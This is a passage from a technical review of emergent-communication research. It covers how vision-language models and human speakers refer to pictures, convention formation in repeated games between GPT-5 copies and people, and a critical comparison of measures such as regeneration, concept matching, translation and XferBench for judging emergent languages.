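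People relied much more on location. Ma and colleagues tested this preference with simple pictures of two objects, where the speaker could choose among words such as "left", "smaller" and "lighter". People were more likely to choose a word when the difference it named was more obvious, and they slightly favoured position over size. Three LLaVA models, which are open vision-language models, were much less sensitive to how obvious the difference was.

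The same experiment gives a reason to distrust automatic scores. GPT-4o's default descriptions scored 80.8 on a CLIP-based measure and people's spoken descriptions scored 71.6, although human listeners did far better with the spoken ones. Human listeners found the target from 92% of the spoken descriptions, while a model listener found it from only 65%. Captioners trained with game rewards learn from similar automatic scores.

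### Paying for words that move the eyes

Someone who hears a description often looks towards the target before the sentence ends, and the movement of the eyes indicates which words helped. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, used this to train Molmo-7B as a speaker. They first trained a listener model on almost 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements during spoken descriptions. For each word, this listener predicts where a person would look. In one version of the reward, word t earns

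$$r_t=\frac{d(g_{t-1},b)-d(g_t,b)}{d(g_0,b)}$$

where gₜ is the predicted gaze point after the word, b is the box around the target, and d is the distance between them. Suppose the gaze starts 400 pixels from a bowl, moves to 300 pixels away at "bowl" and reaches it at "left". The two words earn 0.25 and 0.75. Further words earn nothing if the gaze stays on the bowl. The rewards for any description that ends with the gaze on the target add up to 1, so the speaker can't raise the total by adding words.

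A simpler version rewards every word if the gaze reaches the target at any point. For comparison, Wright and Suhr also trained speakers with an ordinary model listener that points at the object. They tested the descriptions with people on 800 examples, half of them from Ma and colleagues' collection. Three people heard each description, which counted as successful if at least two clicked on the target.

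| Speaker | Success with people | Words | Seconds to find target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, no game training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze listener, any look at target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze listener, movement towards target | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary listener, movement towards target | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary listener, final choice only | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

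The rise to 80.0% and the reduction to 4.0 words appear in the same sentence of the abstract, but they come from different speakers. The speaker that used 4.0 words was about as successful as the original Molmo, with roughly a quarter of the words. Rewarding only the final choice gave the highest success but also made the descriptions longer.

Most of the brevity seems to come from rewarding each word separately rather than from gaze. When the ordinary listener pointed at a place after every word, the same formula produced descriptions averaging 4.4 words, and the 1.6-point difference in success could be chance. Gaze had a clearer effect on what the speaker mentioned. Only the speaker with the gaze listener and the distance reward mostly gave locations, as people do. For a bowl of sauce, the original Molmo wrote 20 words about its colour, border, contents and position. The trained speaker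 wrote "Bottom-left", and a person wrote "bowl on bottom left". The shorter descriptions were also more often ambiguous, so the speaker had not fully learned which words it could leave out.

### Shorter names over repeated games

When the same pictures come back, a speaker can use fewer words by relying on what the listener has already learned. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained a vision-language model to do this in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. Its messages to people became 41% shorter over a game with photographs. Each game had 20 rounds with the same four pictures, each the target five times. The training favoured the shortest description that succeeded, and used 500 simulated games and no human conversations.

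The method didn't directly favour repeating earlier wording, but the speaker learned to reuse its words and drop those that didn't help. In one game, it stopped mentioning kites because they didn't distinguish two of the pictures. The method also worked with tangrams, which are abstract figures made of geometric pieces and have no usual names. Over a game with people, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, people responded 35% faster than to a speaker that didn't adapt.

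Here too, a speaker trained only for success was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer. After the photograph games, people had no clear preference between the speakers. Some human speakers don't shorten their descriptions either. Vaduguru and colleagues found that 9 of 30 people who described photographs, and 6 of 12 who described tangrams, kept introducing new wording late in the game.

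*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses a related method, training language models on examples from human conversations. Afterwards, the models were better at forming such conventions in repeated games, even though they hadn't been trained on those games.

### Copies of one model, and people

GPT-4o's high scores came from games with a copy of itself. To compare the copy with human listeners, Carmeli and colleagues had 15 people read GPT-4o's messages about artificial flags. When the messages were natural descriptions of up to five words, people found the target 85% of the time and GPT-4o 97%. When each message was a single invented word with no definition, people found the target 43% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. The gap with natural descriptions could mean only that GPT-4o was better at matching flags to descriptions. The larger gap with invented words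 suggests that a copy can also guess how the speaker coins them, although a harder task leaves more room for any advantage.

The clearest test comes from *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of players described ten tangrams to each other over 50 rounds and swapped roles after every round. The model was GPT-5, and people weren't told whether their partner was human.

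| Pair | Success at start | Success by the end | Words at start | Words by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | – | about 30 |

Near-perfect success between copies of a model doesn't show that people would understand the messages. GPT-5 did better with itself than people did with each other, but pairs of one person and GPT-5 did far worse than either. One reason may be that people and GPT-5 see different things in the figures. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions were comparisons, such as "the ice skater". Between copies of GPT-5, only 5% were, and most of the rest described shapes and angles at least in part. Jones and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Messages in its games with people became as short as those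 between two people, and success improved, but it remained well below that of human pairs.

Two copies can agree without having adapted to each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents played with boards of 20 tangram pieces and succeeded in 95% of rounds. They used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for human pairs in an earlier collection of games. The researchers then matched descriptions of the same piece by agents that had never played together. These shared as many words as the descriptions of real partners did. Among people, real partners shared more words than strangers, and the difference grew during the game. (The human comparison is less exact, because the matched descriptions only had to concern pieces with the same outline, which could differ in colour or size.)

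This is consistent with the rise from 56% to 99% in the earlier game, because the GPT-5 agents received feedback after each round and could learn which figure a description belonged to. But if any two copies of the model would have written much the same description, their agreement is no evidence that they could reach agreement with a person.

Results for pairs of models also depend on the set-up. *TRACE* (2026) describes a test of five models in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds of a tangram game, while pairs of models formed no comparable conventions. In the basket-matching experiment of Zeng and colleagues, two copies of GPT-5.2 got worse, falling from 92% in the first round to 77% in the fourth. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, success began at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. Human pairs improved from 80% to over 90%. GPT-5.2 generally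 did worse with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 than with a copy of itself, but each of these mixed pairings played at most two games.

Part of that decline may have been a memory problem, since the prompt left out the pictures from earlier rounds. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, kept those pictures in the prompt, and pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 were both highly accurate. When the prompt asked them to be informative but concise, GPT-5.2 still used 1,251 words per round of twelve baskets and GPT-5.5 used 710. A more forceful prompt, which told them to track their earlier descriptions and shorten them, cut those word counts by 63% and 76%, respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words to identify each basket, with 97.5% success.

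GPT-5.5, the latest model in these games, can therefore be brief when a prompt explains how. But it played only with copies of itself, and Zeng and colleagues warn that a copy may accept a proposed name more readily than a different model or a person would. It called a basket "bunny red eye", and no person had to identify the basket from that name.

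## Five measures compared on one emergent language

A person can guess what GPT-5.5 meant by "bunny red eye" but not what a string of arbitrary symbols means, so researchers need other ways to find out what such strings convey. They use many different measures, and Peters and colleagues note in their survey that results are still hard to compare between studies. In *EmCom-Diffusion* (July 2026), Haruumi Omoto and Tadahiro Taniguchi applied five measures to the messages of a single pair of agents.

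Omoto and Taniguchi wanted to know how much of a photograph's visible content someone could recover from the speaker's message without the original listener. The speaker and listener trained on COCO photographs with 128 candidates, and the speaker then described 5,000 new photographs, using eight symbols for each from a set of 256. Four existing measures address the question indirectly. Referential success depends on the listener's choices, topographic similarity on distances between messages, concept matching on a list of object names, and supervised translation on human captions. Omoto and Taniguchi's own measure uses an image generator to rebuild the photograph from the message.

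### The same messages with easier and harder distractors

Omoto and Taniguchi used the photographs with the highest CLIP similarity to the target as hard distractors. They didn't retrain the agents, so the columns below differ only in the distractors.

| Candidates | Success, random distractors | Success, hard distractors | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.8% | 71.4% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 96.6% | 63.8% | 1% |
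| 1,000 | 79.8% | 55.2% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 49.8% | 50.8% | 0.02% |

With 100 candidates, the choice of distractors changes success by 33 points. Levy and colleagues trained new agents for each kind of distractor, so their codes changed along with the test. Here the messages and the listener stay the same. (With 5,000 candidates, both columns use the whole collection, so the one-point difference has no significance.)

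The listener fails in about 29% of rounds when only the 31 most similar photographs are present (the hard column), and in about 49% when all 4,999 others are. More than half of its failures against the full set therefore involve those 31 near neighbours.

Each number is a sound measurement of how well the messages work for one task, so Omoto and Taniguchi go too far when they conclude that referential success reflects the test set-up and not the content of the message. The gap between the columns suggests that the messages convey the kind of scene more reliably than the details that separate similar scenes. An experimenter can also avoid choosing distractors by always using the whole collection, although the result then depends on the collection. A more serious weakness is that the score comes from a joint listener.

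### Matching symbols to concepts

Concept matching tries to build a dictionary. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, count how often each symbol occurs in messages about each concept, then search for the one-to-one pairing of symbols and concepts with the highest total count:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\max_{B}\sum_{(w,c)\in B}q_{wc}}{\sum_i\max(m_i,\,l_i)}$$

Here q is the number of times symbol w occurs with concept c, and B is a pairing that uses no symbol or concept twice. In round i, the message has mᵢ symbols and the human description has lᵢ concepts.

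Suppose the speaker sends 4 7 for a red circle, 9 7 for a blue circle and 5 7 for another red circle. The best pairing matches 7 with "circle" (three times), 9 with "blue" (once) and 4 with "red" (once), for a total of 5 out of a possible 6, or 0.83. Symbol 5 also means "red", but it isn't counted because each word can be paired with only one symbol.

Carmeli and colleagues tested the measure on games in which the listener sorts pictures or objects into targets and distractors, so guessing is right half the time. In one game with 50 concepts, the listener was right 86% of the time, but the speaker used only 18 words and the match score was 0.38. In one of the games they set up badly on purpose, the listener was right 99.1% of the time, but the match score was 0.001. The speaker used 3,899 different words for 17 concepts in 1,000 four-word messages, so it hardly ever repeated a word.

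Such a code is informative, but nobody could write a dictionary for it. The near-zero score may still exaggerate the disorder, because each word was a string of 64 bits and the measure treats two words that differ in one bit as unrelated. It would therefore not detect meaning carried by single bits.

An older measure, from *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018), takes the symbol that points most strongly to a concept and multiplies the probability of the concept given the symbol by the probability of the symbol given the concept. The product is low if the symbol has several meanings or the concept has several symbols. Concept matching is still in use, and *CtD* includes it among five measures of compositionality. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) looks beyond single symbols for rules that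 link patterns in the messages to attributes of the images.

The list of concepts is the difficulty with photographs. Omoto and Taniguchi used COCO's 80 object categories and labeled each photograph only with the category that had the most instances in it, so a picture of one dog and three frisbees counts as "frisbee". At least 176 of the 256 symbols must remain unmatched whatever they convey, and a symbol for "beach" or "at night" gets no credit because neither is on the list. This version of the measure is weaker than the original, which could credit several concepts per message.

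### Rebuilding the picture

Supervised translation replaces the list with whole captions. A network trains on pairs of messages and human captions for the same photographs, then translates messages about new photographs. The score measures how closely the translations resemble the human captions. Details that the captions omit, such as the exact position of a dog or the colour of the light, can't raise the score even if a message conveys them.

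Regeneration avoids human descriptions altogether:

1. The speaker writes a message for every training photograph.
2. Stable Diffusion v1.5, a network that makes pictures from text by gradually removing noise, trains for 10,000 steps to produce each photograph from its message.
3. The speaker describes a new photograph, and the generator makes a picture from the message alone.
4. A vision network turns the original and the generated picture into vectors, and a program computes the cosine between them.

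The score is the average over N new photographs,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi(G(m_i)),\,\phi(x_i)\big)$$

where x is the original photograph, m its message, G the generator and φ the vision network. To check the measure, Omoto and Taniguchi repeated the procedure with human captions, with random symbols, and with one fixed string of symbols for every photograph. They used three vision networks, and a further score compared the generated picture with the photograph's human caption.

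| Input to the generator | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human caption | 0.438 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.313 |
| Emergent message | 0.247 | 0.638 | 0.642 | 0.217 |
| Fixed symbols | 0.031 | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.153 |
| Random symbols | 0.022 | 0.485 | 0.493 | 0.153 |

Pictures made from meaningless fixed symbols already have a CLIP score of 0.49, compared with 0.638 for the emergent messages. The results are therefore easier to interpret as a share of the distance from the fixed symbols to the captions. The emergent messages cover 53% of that distance with DINOv2 and 62% with the other two networks. Because the speaker uses DINOv2, a code fitted to that network's features could have an unfair advantage when DINOv2 also does the scoring, so it matters that the other networks give similar results.

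On the match with the human caption, the emergent messages cover only 40% of the distance. The caption condition has an advantage on this score because the generator received a human caption of the photograph as input. The result could also mean that the emergent messages convey visible things that captions omit.

### What the generator adds

The score depends on both the message and the generator. Even random symbols rarely produced a completely broken picture, because the generator has learned what photographs look like and fills in whatever the message doesn't specify. Omoto and Taniguchi made eight pictures from each of 1,000 messages, changing only the random starting noise. Pictures from the same emergent message differed more from each other than pictures from the same caption, with average distances of 0.259 and 0.176. A plausible detail in a rebuilt picture may therefore come entirely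 from the generator. The scores for random and fixed symbols show how well the generator does without any information about the original photograph.

The finetuning can also make a message seem less informative than it is. Stable Diffusion had already learned to connect English with pictures before the experiment. The finetuning adjusted the vectors that represent the symbols for the emergent code, whereas it adjusted extra weights inside the generator for captions. A low score could mean that the message lacks a detail or that the generator never learned to use it.

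A generator could not reconstruct a new photograph from some codes, such as a hash that records only whether the brightness of each patch is an odd or even number. Omoto and Taniguchi give a hash as an example of a faithful code that would score near zero on topographic similarity, but a code like this one would probably score near zero on regeneration too. A low regeneration score may be appropriate here if the aim is to measure whether messages describe pictures.

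Omoto and Taniguchi also point out that they tested one kind of game and one collection of photographs, and that their score doesn't separate object identity from layout or texture. Their baselines establish that the measure can distinguish an emergent code from meaningless symbols. Ranking two emergent codes is harder, and researchers would need to find out whether the measure can do that before using it to compare games.

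### Choosing between two pictures

To compare the measures directly, Omoto and Taniguchi used each one to choose between two photographs. They took a photograph A, a photograph B that CLIP rated as very similar to A (only about 1% of pairs qualify), and a less similar photograph C. Each measure had to pick B over C from A's message, which random guessing would do half the time. Regeneration picks the photograph that looks more like the picture rebuilt from the message, according to DINOv2. Translation picks the photograph whose human captions are closer to the translated message.

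Similar photographs usually have similar captions, so Omoto and Taniguchi measured how similar B's and C's captions were to A's and limited the difference between the two similarities. Each row is based on 10,000 sets of three photographs.

| Largest difference in caption similarity | Regeneration | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70.8% | 73.6% |
| 0.10 | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| 0.05 | 63.5% | 57.1% |
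| 0.02 | 63.3% | 55.4% |

Translation scored slightly higher than regeneration under the loosest limit, but it lost 18 points under the tightest, while regeneration lost about eight. Much of translation's loss comes from the test itself, because even a perfect translation, which reproduced A's captions word for word, would be about equally close to the captions of B and C. Comparing the translation with the two pictures themselves would be fairer, and Levy and colleagues already use a CLIP score to compare translations with pictures. The regeneration column is more informative. Regeneration still scores 63.3%, well above chance, when captions hardly help, so the messages must contain some visible content that the captions don't distinguish.

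The test of topographic similarity is harder to defend. Omoto and Taniguchi chose B and C so that their messages were the same edit distance from A's message, then used topographic similarity to pick the photograph with the closer message. Because the two distances are always equal, the choice is random, and the result would be 50% for any code, even one in which similar pictures always got similar messages.

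| Edit distance of both messages from A's | Regeneration | Topographic similarity | Concept matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 50.0% | 55.3% |

One could instead bias the test against regeneration by choosing B and C to be equally similar to the rebuilt picture. Regeneration would then score 50% by construction, and edit distance might do better. The comparison is also uneven because regeneration can use the photographs B and C, while the other two measures can use only the messages describing them. Topographic similarity is a correlation over a whole language and was not designed for choosing between two pictures.

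Omoto and Taniguchi have a point about individual pairs. Among pairs of photographs whose messages differ by one edit, 81.5% are not visually similar by their standard. But the other 18.5% are, compared with only about 1% of all pairs. At three edits, the similar share falls to 3.7%. A small difference between two messages is therefore weak evidence that their photographs look alike, but message differences do follow visual similarity on average, and topographic similarity is designed to detect that relationship.

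The claim that regeneration, unlike referential success, doesn't depend on distractors is true of the average similarity score. But when regeneration is used to choose between pictures, its success in the tests ranges from 63% to 80%, depending on how the experimenter picked the pictures.

### Teaching a language model with emergent messages

None of the five measures tests whether an emergent language is structured like a human one. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) proposed testing this by training a language model on the emergent language first and checking whether it then learns a human language better. If it does, the two languages presumably share some structure.

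Yao and colleagues' agents played with 256 candidates from the 2.8 million photographs in Conceptual Captions, and the speaker sent up to 15 symbols from a vocabulary of 4,035. The researchers trained a language model to predict the next symbol in the speaker's messages. They then trained it on two million words or word parts of Wikipedia text in a human language and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among at each step. Training first on two million emergent symbols lowered perplexity by 24.6% on average across ten languages.

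At two million symbols, emergent messages were even better practice text than Spanish Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues suggest that short, repetitive messages about pictures are easier to learn from than encyclopedia articles. The advantage didn't last as the amount of text grew. Going from two to 30 million symbols lowered perplexity by only another 2.4% with emergent messages, compared with 23.8% with Spanish.

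They then changed the messages to find out what the benefit depended on, using 15 million symbols of practice text.

| Practice text | Perplexity, Romanian | Perplexity, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Emergent messages | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages with symbols shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages about random vectors | 245 | 489 |
| Messages from an untrained speaker | 313 | 575 |

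Shuffling the messages preserves 81% of the improvement in Romanian and 89% in Hebrew, so the order of the symbols can't matter much, although Yao and colleagues take the result as evidence that it matters. When the agents had to communicate about random vectors instead of photographs, only one of three pairs learned to do so. That pair's messages lowered perplexity in Hebrew to 388, nearly as far as messages about photographs did, so a code can help a model learn Hebrew even if it doesn't describe anything visible.

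The meaning of the messages mattered more when the model had to describe pictures. Yao and colleagues pretrained a captioner to produce emergent messages from photographs, then trained it on 50,000 English captions. Its BLEU score was 27.2, compared with 26.3 without pretraining and 28.2 after pretraining on millions of English captions. In a smaller experiment, pretraining on shuffled messages or meaningless brackets made the captioner worse than no pretraining. The gain from emergent messages almost disappeared when the captioner was trained on all of COCO's captions.

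Corpus transfer takes a lot of computing, so Yao and colleagues looked for a score that could predict its results but needed less, and introduced supervised translation as a measure of emergent languages. Across 200 snapshots of speakers in training, translation quality had a correlation of 0.83 with how well a model later learned Hebrew, compared with 0.74 for referential success and 0.003 for topographic similarity. The snapshots came from only 20 training runs, and some were so early that the agents had barely learned anything, which makes it easier for any score that rises with training to correlate well.

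### XferBench

Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, turned corpus transfer into a standard test that needs only a file of messages. It works in five steps:

1. Create a small language model with random weights.
2. Train it on 15 million symbols of the emergent language.
3. Replace the vectors that represent its vocabulary with new random ones.
4. Train a copy on two million tokens of each of ten human languages, including Basque, Japanese and Urdu, and measure its prediction error (cross-entropy) on new text.
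5. Average the ten errors. A lower score is better.

| Practice text | XferBench score |
|---|---|
| Seven human languages | 5.18–5.25 |
| Symbolic game, large vocabulary | 5.30 |
| Nested brackets | 5.34–5.36 |
| Photograph game of Yao and colleagues | 5.36 |
| Symbolic reconstruction game | 5.36 |
| Symbolic game, small vocabulary | 5.37 |
| Mu and Goodman's games with shapes and birds | 5.37–5.38 |
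| No practice | 5.43 |
| Random symbols | 5.50 |

The human languages scored highest, which supports the test. But the result for the brackets calls for caution. These are meaningless strings of symbols that open and close in the right order, with some symbols much more common than others, and only one emergent language clearly beat them. Its speaker described lists of properties. In the reconstruction game, the agents had barely learned to communicate, since the listener rebuilt the whole object in 0.014% of rounds, yet their messages scored as well as those about photographs.

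Boldt and Mortensen found that XferBench scores correlated strongly with how well a model learned to translate English into French after the same pretraining. However, when they gave the model less translation data and a lower learning rate, pretraining on any emergent language except the best one led to worse translation than no pretraining.

XferBench can also contradict topographic similarity. If a speaker uses a perfectly regular code with one symbol per property to describe objects whose properties are all equally common, topographic similarity would be 1. But the text would have the same even spread of symbols as random text, which had the worst score in the table. Boldt and Mortensen point out that a fully compositional language could therefore be very poor training data for a language model.

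Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, then used a search program to vary the settings of a symbolic game over more than 1,100 trials to get the best score. The three best languages scored better than Hindi, the worst-scoring human language, but well behind the other human languages. They had vocabularies of around 10,000 words, of which the speaker used about 1,000, whereas most emergent languages have fewer than 100. The words didn't follow the human pattern of a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. In the best trial, the speaker was describing lists of 11 numbers, so its messages could convey only those numbers, even though they were among the most human-like ever produced by this measure.

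### Translation without paired examples

To translate messages without paired captions, Levy and colleagues took a language model trained on English and trained it further on the messages, so that it represented both languages. They then trained it with back-translation, which Downey and colleagues had also used, and denoising, in which the model restores deliberately corrupted sentences. The method can work if the two languages describe similar things with similar frequency, because their patterns then resemble each other.

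The BLEU score was only 0.07 for messages from untrained agents, compared with at least 6.1 for trained agents, so the translator didn't get its results just by writing typical captions. Levy and colleagues also ran the method on Chinese captions of COCO photographs and got a BLEU score of 5.65, lower than for any of the four emergent codes. Since people can read Chinese but not the codes, a higher translation score doesn't mean that a language is easier for people to understand. The researchers suggest that Chinese scored lower because the translator had fewer Chinese captions to learn from than emergent messages.

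The scores also only loosely indicate whether a translation fits its picture. Those that compare wording, such as BLEU, had a correlation of just 0.26 with the CLIP score. Levy and colleagues found that codes in which each symbol stood more strictly for one attribute tended to get lower translation scores, so such codes aren't necessarily easy to translate.

### Readable to networks but not to people

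Suppose a speaker's symbols are relabelled, so that 17 always becomes 201 and 4 always becomes 88. Referential success stays the same if the listener reverses the change, for the reason Denamganaï gave in his proof about reconstruction. The other measures don't change either. Edit distances between messages stay the same, so topographic similarity does too. Concept matching finds the same pairing under new names. The translator and the image generator learn the new symbols from examples as easily as the old ones. XferBench starts from a model with random weights, so it makes no difference which number stands for which word.

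The same relabelling would turn English into a cipher. Apart from random variation in training, all of these measures would give the cipher the same score as ordinary English, though a reader would understand only the ordinary English. The measures can detect information and structure, which a language needs, but not whether its words have the meanings that people give them.

Yao and colleagues print some of their speaker's messages beside human captions. The message for a large passenger plane in flight begins 2340 2403 2308, and the one for a kitchen begins with 1777 repeated four times. They suggest that 2340 may introduce vehicles and that a repeated 1777 may introduce indoor scenes. But the message for a large airplane and a truck beside a building also begins with 1777, as does one for bicycles on a sidewalk. A reader could not confidently tell from these examples alone what either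 number means.

A translation network can do better because it has far more examples. The one in *EmCom-Diffusion* went through the messages for 118,287 photographs ten times, with a human caption beside every message. A person who studied that much material might learn the code too, but would probably have to start again with the next pair of agents. Levy and colleagues trained several pairs on the same game, translated their messages about the same photographs, and found almost no correlation between the quality of one pair's translations and another's. They take this as a sign that each pair had developed its own language.
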